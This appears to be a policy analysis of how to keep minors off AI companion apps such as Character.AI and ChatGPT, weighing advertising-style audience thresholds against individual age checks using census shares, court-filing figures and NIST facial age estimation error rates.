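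An audience threshold is hard to apply to influencer posts and humorous content from betting brands, because they spread through sharing as well as paid placement. The House of Lords Liaison Committee said in *Gambling Harm—Time for Action* (2026) that such content marketing blurs the line between advertising and editorial material and "appeals strongly to children". The ASA (2026) replied to similar criticism from parliamentarians by pointing to five recent rulings on content marketing. Those rulings show that the rules apply to this material, but not that they limit how much of it children see.

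### How far exposure is tied to harm

The evidence linking alcohol adverts to underage drinking is fairly strong, though it doesn't show how much drinking a given threshold prevents. Ross and colleagues (2018) cite at least 25 longitudinal studies, which follow young people over time. In these studies, exposure to the adverts was associated with starting to drink, drinking more on each occasion or suffering harm from drinking. This design helps to establish that the adverts came first, but it doesn't rule out that teenagers already inclined to drink watch more of the programmes where the adverts appear.

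Research on individual brands shows a steeper rise in drinking with exposure to adverts. *Too young to pour* reports that 0.3% of underage people who had seen no adverts for a brand drank it, compared with 8.7% of those with high exposure. Part of that gap may reflect which brand teenagers choose rather than whether they drink at all.

Trends over time also show that other influences affect teenage drinking more than advertising does. According to Jernigan and colleagues, youth exposure to alcohol adverts on American television rose by 71% between 2001 and 2009. The FTC reported that teenage drinking had declined significantly since 1995. The adverts may have slowed the decline, but the rise in exposure did not reverse it.

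The evidence is weaker for gambling. In the Gambling Commission's *Young people's exposure to gambling* (2025), 7% of those who recalled adverts said the adverts had prompted them to spend unplanned money on gambling, though teenagers may overestimate or underestimate what influenced them. In the 2026 survey, the share who had gambled fell to 26%, even as reports of influencer adverts rose (Johnny K., *UK Reports Fall in Underage Gambling Participation*, 2026). Industry analysts dispute some of the survey's figures (Bjoerck, *Fact or fantasy?*, 2026).

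### The argument from proportionality

The industry argues that it can't reach adults through mass media without also reaching some minors. Alcohol is legal for adults, and 56.5% of Americans aged 21 or over had drunk it in the past month when the FTC reported. On this view, a 14.6% minor share is normal for advertising to adults, and much lower exposure would mean withdrawing from programmes whose viewers are overwhelmingly adult. The ASA similarly argues that a rule keeping every such advert from children would be disproportionate.

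The argument is strong against a total ban but weaker against moderate tightening. The cable studies suggest that advertisers could avoid most breaches by dropping a few programmes, and the local-market study suggests that a 15% limit would reduce youth exposure more than it would reduce advertising.

In September 2026, a UK House of Lords committee recommended a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising, with some exemptions, as the most effective way to reduce gambling harm. The industry disputed the committee's data and warned that customers would move to illegal operators (Bjoerck, 2026, *Industry challenges the evidence behind the Lords' call*). In November, the government rejected the ban and most of the committee's proposals on online advertising (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Government Rejects Lords Call for a Gambling Ad Ban*).

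## What would an audience threshold mean for a companion app?

The American alcohol industry uses the census to set the audience threshold for its adverts. If lawmakers did the same for companion apps with an age limit of 18, the threshold would be 77.9% adults, because 22.1% of the people counted in the 2020 census were under 18.

### A large app and a small one

Suppose one app has 20 million American users, 9% of them minors, and another has 50,000 users, 30% of them minors. The first app passes and stays open with 1.8 million minors, 120 times as many as the second app, which fails and closes with 15,000.

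The table compares this result with an individual check that has the illustrative error rates from the earlier town example, passing 8% of minors as adults and wrongly stopping 4% of adults. The comparison assumes that an app that fails the threshold shuts down and that no minor borrows an account.

| App | Rule | Minors who keep access | Adults who lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (1.8 million minors, 18.2 million adults) | Threshold | 1,800,000 | 0 |
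| Large | Individual check | 144,000 | 728,000 |
| Small (15,000 minors, 35,000 adults) | Threshold | 0 | 35,000 |
| Small | Individual check | 1,200 | 1,400 |

On the large app, using an audience threshold instead of individual age checks avoids wrongly refusing 728,000 adults but leaves 1.66 million more minors talking to the companion. On the small app, 35,000 adults lose access to a legal product because of who else uses it.

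Failing an audience threshold is a much smaller problem for an advertiser than for a companion app company. A brewer whose chosen programme has too young an audience can buy space on another programme. A companion app can't switch audiences, so a company that fails must close the app, find out which users are minors and remove them, or change the age mix of its users.

### Passing by adding adults

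Changing the mix of users is often the easiest way to get under the threshold. An app with 300,000 minors among 1 million users has a minor share of 30% and fails. If it recruits 400,000 more adults, the same 300,000 minors make up 21.4% of 1.4 million users, and the app passes.

An app with M minors passes a limit of t if it has at least M × (1 − t) / t adults. At 22.1%, that is about 3.5 adults for every minor. The app in the example therefore needs about 1,057,000 adults, or 357,000 more than it started with. It could instead turn away about 101,000 minors, but it would have to identify them and would lose them as customers, so a company that earns money from its users will usually prefer to add adults.

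The minor share can also rise without the app admitting any more children. If 100,000 of the new adults cancel, it reaches 23.1% and the app fails again. Alcohol advertisers average several months of data to smooth out such swings. A companion rule would need to do the same, because an app that opened and closed with each quarter's figures would keep cutting off both adults and minors from something they may be attached to. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, raised a similar worry about the company's 2025 ban on teenagers' chats, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*.

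A company could also lower its reported share of minors by choosing what counts as the product. Meta offers AI characters inside Facebook, Instagram and its Meta AI app. If the rule counted everyone on Facebook, a character feature used mostly by 14-year-olds could pass because millions of adults use the site for other things. To prevent this, the rule would have to count only the people who use the companion.

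It could go further and count the users of each character, as the alcohol codes judge television by the programme and not by the channel. Character.AI's users create the characters, so a school romance character might have mostly underage users on a platform where nine users in ten say they are adults. A separate count for each character would catch this. But it would also produce many tiny audiences, for which percentages are unreliable, as the alcohol industry found with small radio stations.

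### Where Character.AI would fall

The best figures on Character.AI come from court papers, because its owner filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and dozens of state attorneys general intervened. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states' notice to the court cited a Kentucky complaint based on the company's own records. By 13 March 2025, people had created more than 21.6 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. Those accounts made up about 9.7% of the total, less than half of a 22.1% limit.

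The company's public statements are consistent with this. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said in 2025 that "sub-10 percent" of users reported being under 18, according to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. SiliconANGLE (2025) expected the ban on under-18s to remove about 10% of 20 million users.

A threshold would therefore have imposed no requirements on Character.AI in March 2025, when families were already suing it over harm to their children. That October, the company decided to end open-ended chats for under-18s, which went much further than the threshold would have required.

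All of these figures rely on users to state their own age. The states argued that Character.AI had probably classified a significant amount of minors' data as adult data, and Anand said the company could not know the "real numbers" until it began using an age-detection model. But the error would have to be large to change the result. For the minor share to reach 22.1%, or 4.8 million accounts, about 2.7 million of the accounts registered as adult, or one in seven, would have to belong to minors. About 56% of the minors would have to have lied about their age. If 50% had lied, the highest rate in the surveys the FTC cited, the true minor share would be 19.4%, and the app would still pass.

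A Pew survey also suggests that the declared figure is not wildly wrong. It found that 9% of US teenagers used Character.AI, or about 1.9 million of the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17. The comparison with 2.1 million accounts is loose, since one person can open several accounts and teenagers may not admit to using the app, but it is some evidence against several million hidden minors.

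Character.AI has also probably shrunk. The company reported 20 million monthly users in 2025. The states' later filing cited 12 million users, according to *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman* (Rijo, 2026). If both figures measure the same thing, the loss of 2 million declared minors explains only a quarter of the drop.

### Who belongs in the comparison

Character.AI passes so easily partly because the 22.1% limit includes babies. Including young children makes some sense for television, since toddlers watch it with their parents. But a three-year-old cannot hold a typed conversation with a chatbot, and many American online services set their minimum age at 13.

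About 8% of Americans aged 13 or over are under 18. If the limit were set at that share, an app would need 11 or 12 adults for every minor, and Character.AI would fail at 9.7%, even if every user had told the truth about their age. By this measure, teenagers are over-represented on Character.AI. The census figure for the whole population doesn't show this because it includes children under 13.

The 8% limit better matches the alcohol industry's aim of avoiding disproportionately young audiences. Companies would resist this limit because the most popular service would fail it.

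### Accounts, people, minutes or messages

The result also depends on what a company counts. Suppose minors hold 150,000 of an app's 1 million accounts, but only 400,000 people used the app in the past month, 80,000 of them minors. The active minors spend an hour a day on it and send two messages a minute, while the active adults spend half an hour a day and send one message a minute.

| What the rule counts | Minors | All users | Minor share | Result at 22.1% |
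|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts ever created | 150,000 | 1,000,000 | 15% | Pass |
| People active in the past month | 80,000 | 400,000 | 20% | Pass |
| Minutes a day | 4.8 million | 14.4 million | 33% | Fail |
| Messages a day | 9.6 million | 19.2 million | 50% | Fail |

Counting accounts is the weakest way to measure the audience. An adult who tried the app once in 2023 and never came back still counts, so the company has a reason never to delete the account. Counting active users solves that problem but treats a child who chats for four hours a day the same as one who opened the app once.

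The concern about attachment is mostly about exposure, and minutes come closest to measuring it. But a company could lower minors' share of minutes by keeping adults talking longer, a perverse result for a rule about a product that may cause dependence. Message counts are even worse because they depend on typing speed and the length of the chatbot's replies.

Time spent might have mattered for Character.AI. Anand said that users spent an average of 80 minutes a day chatting, close to YouTube's 84, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. With minors at 9.7% of users, they would account for 22.1% of the minutes if they spent about 2.6 times as long on the app as adults did. The average minor would then spend roughly three hours a day on it, and the average adult 70 minutes.

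Some teenagers certainly used it that much. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* mentions young "power users", and Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours a day while it phased out their chats. But an average of three hours is hard to believe, so Character.AI would probably have passed a test based on minutes as well. With an 8% limit, it would fail that test unless teenagers used it noticeably less than adults.

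Outsiders can measure some of a companion app's traffic without the company's help, but not its users' ages, which matter most for an audience threshold. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that Character.AI's website gets about 184 million visits a month. That figure excludes the mobile app and isn't broken down by age. Television advertisers can buy audience figures by age from an independent measurement company, while a regulator of companion apps would depend much more on what the companies know or choose to ask their users.

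### Minor share, minor reach and a fixed cap

Every version so far limits minors' share of an app's audience. A rule could instead limit reach, the percentage of the 73 million Americans under 18 who use the app, or cap the number of minors who use it. The table applies a 22.1% share limit and an illustrative cap of 100,000 minors to the apps from the earlier examples.

| App | Minors | Minor share | Minor reach | Share limit of 22.1% | Cap of 100,000 minors |
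|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million users | 1,800,000 | 9% | 2.5% | Pass | Fail |
| 1 million users | 300,000 | 30% | 0.4% | Fail | Fail |
| The same app with 400,000 more adults | 300,000 | 21.4% | 0.4% | Pass | Fail |
| 50,000 users | 15,000 | 30% | 0.02% | Fail | Pass |

The share limit and the cap give different results for three of the four apps. Recruiting adults doesn't help a company meet a cap, and growth makes it harder to meet. But the cap would allow an app made entirely for 14-year-olds, as long as it had fewer than 100,000 of them. A hundred apps with 15,000 minors each would all meet the cap, even though they would have 1.5 million minors between them.

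Within one country, a cap and a reach limit are equivalent, but the same cap is a different share of children in countries of different sizes. In eSafety's survey, 5% of Australians aged 10 to 17 had used Character.AI, or about 125,000 of the 2.5 million children in that age group. A cap of 100,000 would be 4% of that age group in Australia and well under 1% in the United States, so a reach limit would be easier to use across countries.

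Reach is hard to measure for small apps. In the same survey, 1% had used Chai, 0.4% Chub AI and 0.3% Nomi. With 1,950 respondents, Nomi's figure is about six children.

A more basic problem with caps and reach limits is that they require individual age checks in practice. An app capped at 100,000 minors can turn away additional minors only by working out which new users are minors. Once a company has a check good enough to enforce the cap, it is hard to justify letting the first 100,000 minors stay.

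A share limit avoids this, because a company can meet it without knowing any particular user's age. A lawmaker who wanted a purely statistical rule could offset the weaknesses of both measures by using a share limit for small apps, where it catches products aimed at young people, and requiring individual checks once an app's reach is high.

### How well the comparison with advertising holds

Unlike a broadcaster, a companion company knows a great deal about its users. Character.AI linked each chat to the user's profile, internet address and other metadata, and gave risk scores to users it flagged, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that people talk with its characters for weeks or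 months and that the company keeps every exchange. A company that scores individual users for risk can't easily argue that it can only estimate its audience as a whole, though it may still be wrong about a user's age.

Companion apps also involve far more exposure than alcohol adverts. Young Americans saw about 190 alcohol adverts a year on cable television in the late 2010s. At thirty seconds each, that is about 95 minutes a year, slightly more than the average Character.AI user spent chatting in a day.

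The most important difference is that a 15-year-old who sees a beer advert still has to get hold of beer, and shops are supposed to check the age of anyone who looks young. Alcohol thresholds have always had this individual check behind them, so an advert that reaches a minor does limited damage on its own. A companion app has no such later check, and its conversation is more like the beer than the advert. The alcohol codes' age check for direct dialogue reflects a similar distinction.

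An audience threshold also depends on everyone receiving the same thing. The share of adults watching a programme is some evidence of whether the programme and its adverts suit adults. But a chatbot writes a new conversation for each user. If a 14-year-old is confiding in a character about trouble at school, the fact that most other users are in their twenties does not change that conversation.

The comparison has some force. Companion apps are legal for adults, and a rule that inconveniences every adult to protect a minority of users needs a justification, just as a total ban on alcohol adverts would. Companies in other media also decide whom their products are for. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, compared Character.AI's voluntary age limit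 to film and video game ratings. But the ASA's proportionality argument depends on having no practical way to separate children from adults, and an app with user accounts has at least an imperfect way to do so.

An audience threshold fits some parts of these services better than others. Character.AI kept its videos, stories and streams open to under-18s after it ended their chats. When many users watch the same video, it is a form of publishing, so a threshold could apply to it much as it does to a television programme, and to adverts for companion apps without any adjustment. Stories are a harder case. The states complained that the ban on open-ended chat didn't cover them, which suggests they saw stories as closer to a conversation than to a film.

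### The case for a threshold

The best argument for thresholds is that they let adults stay anonymous. When Character.AI's age-detection model mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult can prove their age through an outside company, Persona, for instance by showing a government ID. Under a threshold, the company could survey a random sample of users without linking the answers to their accounts. This matters more for a companion than for most products, because people tell it things they wouldn't tell anyone else. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company's proposed sale terms did not limit how the buyer could use or pass on the chats. Users therefore have good reason not to want an ID check linked to their chats.

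The second argument is cost. Nomi told eSafety that it had seven staff, none assigned solely to trust and safety. A firm that size can afford a survey. The distillers' code accepts a survey of 300 subscribers for an unmeasured magazine. A random sample of 300 users that found 15% minors would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, enough to show that the app was under 22.1%. But minors who lied about their age at sign-up may lie again in the survey.

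Heavier demands may push small firms out of a market. While eSafety was questioning companies about child protection, Chub AI withdrew from Australia, and Chai later stopped offering free chats there. Cost may not have been the reason in either case, and some regulators would consider it a success if a service with no trust and safety staff withdrew.

The third argument is that a threshold would influence how companies design their apps. Jain said that an age limit "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", since the products can manipulate adults too. An individual check keeps minors out but leaves the product unchanged. Under a threshold, an app needs 3.5 adults for each teenager it attracts, so a company near the limit has a financial reason to drop the schoolroom characters and stop hiring influencers whom teenagers follow.

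That incentive pushes companies towards products for adults, which are not necessarily safer. One easy way to make a companion more adult is to make it more sexual, and the minors who stayed would see worse material than before. An adult label doesn't reliably deter children either. In eSafety's survey, 2% of children, or about a quarter of those who had used any companion, had used a companion app intended for people aged 18 or over.

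The incentive also disappears for an app that is well under the limit. Character.AI had 19.5 million accounts registered as adult and 2.1 million declared minors, so it could have added another 3.4 million declared minors and still met a 22.1% limit.

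## How do individual age checks work on a chatbot?

Most age checks on chatbots run in stages. The service first guesses each user's age from the account. It then asks for a selfie or an identity document only from users it has marked as likely minors who say they are adults. ChatGPT and Character.AI both work this way and send disputed cases to Persona.

The stages use different methods because each method fails for some users. A passport gives an exact birth date, but many people don't have one. Guessing age from behaviour requires nothing from the user, but it can't work on a first visit.

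### Documents and records

In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and usually takes a selfie. The checker confirms that the document is genuine, reads the birth date and compares the two faces. Some systems read the document's chip instead of a photo, which gives a stronger guarantee, according to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), a review by German researchers.

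Chatbot companies rarely run individual age checks themselves. When a ChatGPT user uploads an ID, an outside company called Persona needs to see the name, birth date and photo, but the user can cover the ID number. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction, and Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Character.AI told users Persona keeps their IDs for one week.

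The alternative is to ask an organisation that already knows the user's age. For example, the user logs in to a bank, and the bank confirms their age to the checker. Persona's *Verifying Age* lists a version that uses mobile phone operators' records and a credit card check, which tests whether the card is valid and relies on the common legal requirement that cardholders be adults.

KGI's *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a technical assessment from Georgetown University, rates government IDs as accurate but notes that many people, especially minors, don't have one. This matters less when the age limit is 18, because only adults have to prove their age. With a limit of 16, 16-year-olds would have to prove theirs, and in Germany, for instance, the law doesn't require teenagers under 16 to have an identity card.

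### Facial age estimation

Facial age estimation needs only a camera. Persona describes its process in three steps. First, the phone checks the lighting, blur and size of the face and tells the user how to fix any problem. It then sends the image to Persona's servers, where a neural network trained on more than a million images estimates an age, such as 19.4. Finally, rules written by the client company turn that number into a pass, a fail or a request for a document, so two chatbots that use Persona can treat the same face differently.

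The software can also run on the user's own phone. The messaging service Discord now requires this of any company that estimates its users' ages from their faces, according to Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ*.

The estimates are often wrong by a year or two. On a benchmark of about 200,000 samples, Persona's average error was 1.77 years for people aged 13 to 17, 2.30 years for those aged 18 to 24 and 3.63 years for those aged 25 to 70. A chatbot with an age limit of 18 would therefore admit many 17-year-olds if it passed everyone whose estimate was 18 or more.

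The usual remedy is a safety buffer, which sets the pass mark some years above the legal age. Anyone whose estimate falls below the mark has to prove their age another way. Shops that follow a "Challenge 25" policy do the same when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID.

The table shows how three pass marks would affect three people. It assumes that the age estimates follow a bell curve centred on the person's true age, with a spread that matches Persona's averages.

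| Pass mark | Chance that someone aged 17½ passes | Chance that someone aged 19½ needs another check | Chance that someone aged 30½ needs another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (no buffer) | 41% | 30% | 0.3% |
| 21 (three-year buffer) | 6% | 70% | 2% |
| 25 (seven-year buffer) | under 0.1% | 97% | 11% |

The buffer keeps out most 17-year-olds, but the adults it inconveniences are almost all young. With a pass mark of 21, most 19-year-olds need a document even though they are adults, while 30-year-olds almost always pass with a selfie. Persona recommends a buffer of 2.5 to 3 years. In its own results with a pass mark of 25, about 2% of 18- to 20-year-olds passed, close to the 3% in the table.

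A buffer doesn't help when the software makes a very large mistake. In an Australian government trial, Persona's software estimated that one 15-year-old was 62. Persona reports that 0% of under-18s passed when the pass mark was 25, so the 0% is either rounded or from a different test.

### Inference from behaviour

Age inference uses data the service already has, which can include conversation topics, writing style, the hours when someone is active and the age of the account. The service's own software uses this data to assign a category, such as "probably under 18", which it stores with the account. Character.AI judged users' ages partly by the type of character they chose to chat with, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Persona sells a version that uses the age and digital footprint of an email address to judge whether its owner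 is likely to be over 13, 16 or 18.

Services often hold signals of a user's age even if they don't set out to check it. Georgetown Law (2025) studied Character.AI, Roblox and TikTok and identified five places where these signals can appear, including the data that apps send over the network, the categories used to target adverts and the language users write in.

Inference can also run continuously. Lueks and colleagues point out that it is the only method that might detect when an adult hands an account to a child, because the behaviour changes. But it needs time to collect data and has difficulty distinguishing people a year apart in age. KGI considers it better as a backup than as the main check.

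The delay matters more on a companion app, where the first message can begin a romantic role-play, than on ChatGPT, which few children confide in from the first session. A user can also keep opening new accounts, each without a history.

### Parents, operating systems and app stores

Parents can do the checking instead. With Apple's Screen Time or Google's Family Link, a parent sets up the child's device and chooses what it can open. The device enforces the choice without sending anything to the chatbot company. The parent can also set the device to request approval whenever the child tries to open something new.

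A chatbot company would find it much harder to collect parental consent itself. According to Lueks and colleagues, it would have to identify the child, find out who the legal parents are, verify that the person answering is one of them, and then ask for consent. Finding out who the parents are is the hardest step, because few countries record legal parenthood in documents that a website could check.

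Device controls work when parents use them, but Lueks and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 47% of parents fully used the controls on their children's phones. Parents also need to know what to block, and many don't know that their child uses a companion app. ChatGPT's parental controls instead let a parent manage some settings on a teenager's linked account, without giving the parent access to the conversations.

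An operating system can also send a service information about its user's age. On Apple devices, Discord users can select Apple's age range option and agree to share their range. Discord then learns whether they belong in its adult or teen group, but not their birth date. Unless Apple has checked the age, the signal is only as reliable as the age the user or a parent entered on the account.

App stores can block children from downloading an app, but eSafety found that Apple's age ratings did this only if parents had turned on the controls. In February 2026, Apple announced stricter age checks in Australia for downloading apps rated for adults only.

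A store's check also depends on each app's rating. The charity Internet Matters found Character.AI listed as 17+ in Apple's store and as "Parental Guidance" on Google Play. Blocking the download also doesn't stop anyone from using the website.

### Three ways to pass on the result

Once someone has established a user's age, the result has to reach the chatbot. Lueks and colleagues describe three designs for this. Suppose a 30-year-old wants to open an adults-only companion app.

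In the online design, the app sends the user to an outside checker, which looks at her ID or face and tells the app that she is an adult. She can then start chatting. The checker usually learns which app she was trying to use.

In the device-based design, a user's phone checks her age once and stores the result. When an app requests it, the phone sends a signal that she is over 18. This is easy for companies to adopt because they only have to read the signal. But they have to trust it, and a modified phone could send a false one.

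In the credential-based design, a user proves her age once to a bank or a checking company, which puts a digitally signed credential in a wallet on her phone. When the companion app checks her age, the wallet sends a cryptographic proof that she is over 18. The app can verify the proof without trusting the phone.

A well-designed credential has three privacy properties:

- **Selective disclosure:** the app learns that she is over 18, but not her name or birth date.
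- **Issuer unlinkability:** the bank can't find out where she uses the credential.
- **Verifier unlinkability:** the app can't use the proofs to recognise her when she comes back.

The strongest privacy-preserving age checks use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A simpler version gives the user a batch of single-use tokens, like numbered vouchers marked "over 18". If she uses each one only once, apps can't link her visits, but the issuer could still recognise the numbers. The European Union's framework for digital identity wallets requires that users can prove their age without revealing other information, that apps can't link their visits, and that the issuer can't track them.

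Lueks and colleagues recommend the device and credential designs for checks that use documents or facial estimation. They advise against the online design because the checker can track users, except when a service infers ages from data it already holds. ChatGPT and Character.AI fit that exception in their first stage, but in the second stage they send users to Persona, which uses the online design.

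One advantage of an online check is that a service can repeat it at every visit, so a child would need an adult's help each time. A chatbot loses this advantage if it checks a user once and stores the result with the account.

### What ChatGPT does now

ChatGPT sorts its users into an adult version and a teen version, and the teen version still holds conversations. The current process has five steps:

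1. The user gives a date of birth when creating an account. Anyone who uses ChatGPT without logging in gets the teen version by default.
2. A model predicts whether the account belongs to someone under 18. It looks at general topics of conversation, the times of day when the account is active, patterns of use and the age of the account. The stated age is also a signal, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*.
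3. If the model predicts a minor, the account moves to ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user has stated an adult age or has been using the adult version. The user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age.
4. An adult who disagrees can go to Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. In Italy, it may ask for both.
5. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting that account's age.

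The teen version reduces content such as graphic violence, extreme dieting advice and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* adds that the model should encourage teenagers to look for support in the real world. OpenAI doesn't show teenagers adverts. Adults wrongly placed in the teen version lose some features but keep their accounts and can go on using ChatGPT without proving their age. OpenAI therefore loses less by treating doubtful cases as minors than a service that shuts minors out would.

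The fifth step lets adults opt out of having their behaviour analysed for age, which some will value. But it also turns off the only method that could detect a change of user. If a 19-year-old verifies an account and then gives it to a 14-year-old sister, OpenAI will no longer run the age prediction that might have flagged her.

The teen version also limits only some of the ways a chatbot can act as a companion. A 15-year-old can't easily have a romance with it, but can still go back to it every night to talk about a falling-out with friends.

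### Character.AI's ban and its age check

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would ban minors from open-ended chat, its main product, by 25 November and introduce a new age-assurance system, Fortune (2025) reported. It had already given users who declared an age under 18 a separate version with stricter filters, fewer characters and a notice after an hour of use.

Under-18s still had access to videos and stories, and they could make images and read their old chats. Stories was a new, more structured format. Barlow, in *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*, called it a safe substitute for the open-ended chat teenagers wanted.

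The age check works in five steps, mostly as described in PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025):

1. The user states an age. Someone who enters an age below the minimum can't register, according to Internet Matters. Someone who enters an age from 13 to 17 gets an account without open-ended chat.
2. The system estimates the user's age from login information, activity on the platform and data from third parties.
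3. If it concludes that the user is an adult, the user doesn't have to do anything.
4. If it concludes that the user is a minor, the user can dispute this with a selfie through Persona.
5. If the selfie doesn't settle the matter, Persona asks for an ID. Users who still think the company has misjudged their age can contact its support team.

Internet Matters describes a stricter process in which users must take a selfie before they can chat with characters at all. The company may have changed its process, or the process may differ between countries.

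The check began only in the United States. Users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand reported seeing no prompts, so the ban in those countries probably depended on stated ages at first. eSafety's guide to the app dates the end of under-18 chats in Australia to 25 November 2025, but eSafety's findings from its legal notices date it to early 2026, when the company also introduced age checks there. Australian teenagers who had lied about their age were more likely to lose access at the later date.

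An adult wrongly marked as a minor loses more on Character.AI than on ChatGPT, because they lose the conversations that the app exists to provide. Soon after the launch, some adults complained that the system had marked them as minors and gave them no way to upload an ID.

The system's future depends on Character.AI's sale. When the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, it said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform was still running and that its privacy practices had not changed. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform. The court had scheduled a sale hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

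Character.AI said that the buyer would keep the platform running and maintain its safety and privacy standards, but did not mention the age check or the ban on open-ended chat. In October, a coalition of 40 attorneys general had warned that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

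The sale gives the age check a second purpose. Adults' accounts and chat histories will go to the buyer, but those of under-18s will not. If Character.AI goes by the ages in its own records, the buyer will also receive the chats of any 16-year-old recorded as an adult.

### Chai's subscription gate

Chai has taken a simpler approach in Australia. It told eSafety that it had ended free access there by 8 March 2026. Anyone can still download the app, but only paying subscribers can chat with its companions.

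A price will put off some children, especially those who only want to try the app. But payment is weak evidence of age, because a child might use a parent's card, a gift card or their own debit card. When a customer subscribes through an app store, the store handles the payment, so Chai may never see whose card it was. Persona's credit card check provides somewhat better evidence, because credit card holders usually have to be adults, but a child can borrow a credit card too.

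Chai also earns money from every child who pays, so it has little reason to look for children among its users. During the three months that eSafety examined in 2025, before the subscription rule, Chai took no action against users it found to be under its minimum age.

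## How many minors get past individual checks, and how many adults are wrongly stopped?

Suppose 10 million people apply to use an adults-only companion app, and 1 million of them are minors. The app's age check has a false accept rate of 10% and a false reject rate of 5%. It admits 100,000 minors and stops 450,000 of the 9 million adults. The app then has 8.65 million users, about 1.2% of them minors.

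A 1.2% share of minors is far below the 22.1% that a census-based audience threshold would allow, but the share depends heavily on who applies. If half of the 10 million applicants were minors, the same check would admit 500,000 of them, and they would make up 9.5% of the app's users. The false accept rate would still be 10%, so it is the better number for comparing two checks, while the count of minors admitted is a better guide to harm.

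The share of adults among the people turned away also depends on the mix of applicants. In the first example, the check stops 1.35 million people, a third of them adults. If only 100,000 of the 10 million applicants were minors, it would stop 90,000 minors and 495,000 adults, so more than four in five of the people turned away would be adults.

### Moving the pass mark

A company that estimates age from faces can let fewer minors through by wrongly stopping more adults, or the reverse. The best measurements of this tradeoff come from *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), an ongoing test by the US standards agency NIST. The August 2025 edition covers 33 programs, tested on photos from government files such as immigration applications and border crossings.

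The table applies NIST's error rates for one of them, the latest version from the British company Yoti in that edition, to the 10 million applicants. It counts every adult who falls below the pass mark as stopped, though most services would offer a second check.

| Pass mark | Minors admitted, of 1 million | Adults stopped, of 9 million | Extra adults stopped per extra minor kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
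| 22 | 48,000 | 477,000 | – |
| 25 | 16,000 | 828,000 | 11 |
| 28 | 4,000 | 1,368,000 | 45 |
| 31 | 1,000 | 1,944,000 | 192 |

At a pass mark of 22, the software stops 5.3% of adults, close to the 5% in the opening example, and admits 4.8% of minors, about half the 10% assumed there. Raising the pass mark from 22 to 25 seems like a reasonable trade-off, but raising it from 28 to 31 is hard to defend because it sends another 576,000 adults to a second check to keep out about 3,000 more minors.

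The choice of software matters more than the choice of pass mark. At a mark of 25, Regula's program passes 0.3% of minors and Hangzhuo AIlu's passes 29.3%. Regula's program at a mark of 22 passes fewer minors than Hangzhuo AIlu's at 31, and it stops about a third as many adults. A law that required "facial age estimation with a seven-year buffer" would therefore allow both programs, though one passes about a hundred times as many minors as the other.

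Two choices behind these averages make the software look more accurate. First, NIST weights ages 13 to 17 by its own illustrative formula. A plain average across ages 14 to 17 gives Yoti a false accept rate of 3.3% at a mark of 25, twice the weighted 1.6%. Second, the adult figures assume that people of every age from 18 to 71 are equally likely to apply. At the same mark, Yoti's software stops 91% of 18-year-olds and 76% of 20-year-olds, so a companion app whose adult users are mostly in their early twenties would send most of them to a second check.

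Accuracy also depends on photo quality. For people aged 18 to 24, the average error of Yoti's software was 2.4 years on police mugshots, 3.3 years on immigration office photos and 4.3 years on border photos, which are taken with a webcam and often show the head at an angle. A bedroom selfie is probably closer in quality to the border photos, although an app can ask the user to retake it in better light.

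A service that allows unlimited attempts will have a higher false accept rate than the one NIST measured, because age estimates for the same person vary from photo to photo. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the programs on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who photographs himself every day in nearly the same pose. The estimates moved by one to three years on average from one day's photo to the next, depending on the program. A 17-year-old who narrowly fails one day may therefore pass on another.

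The technology is still improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* covers the edition of 15 May 2026, in which the German company Dermalog achieved 1.7%, the lowest false accept rate at a mark of 25, with a margin of error of one percentage point. Some 2025 rates are lower, but the new figure probably covers a different group of people or set of photos, so the difference doesn't show a decline in accuracy. The same update reports smaller average errors and smaller gaps between demographic groups among the newest programs.

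### Who gets the wrong answer

Most mistakes involve people close to the age limit. The Australian government's Age Assurance Technology Trial, which tested commercial products, described a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of the limit. It concluded that beyond a reasonable buffer, the likelihood of a false decision "tends to zero", as quoted by Biometric Update.

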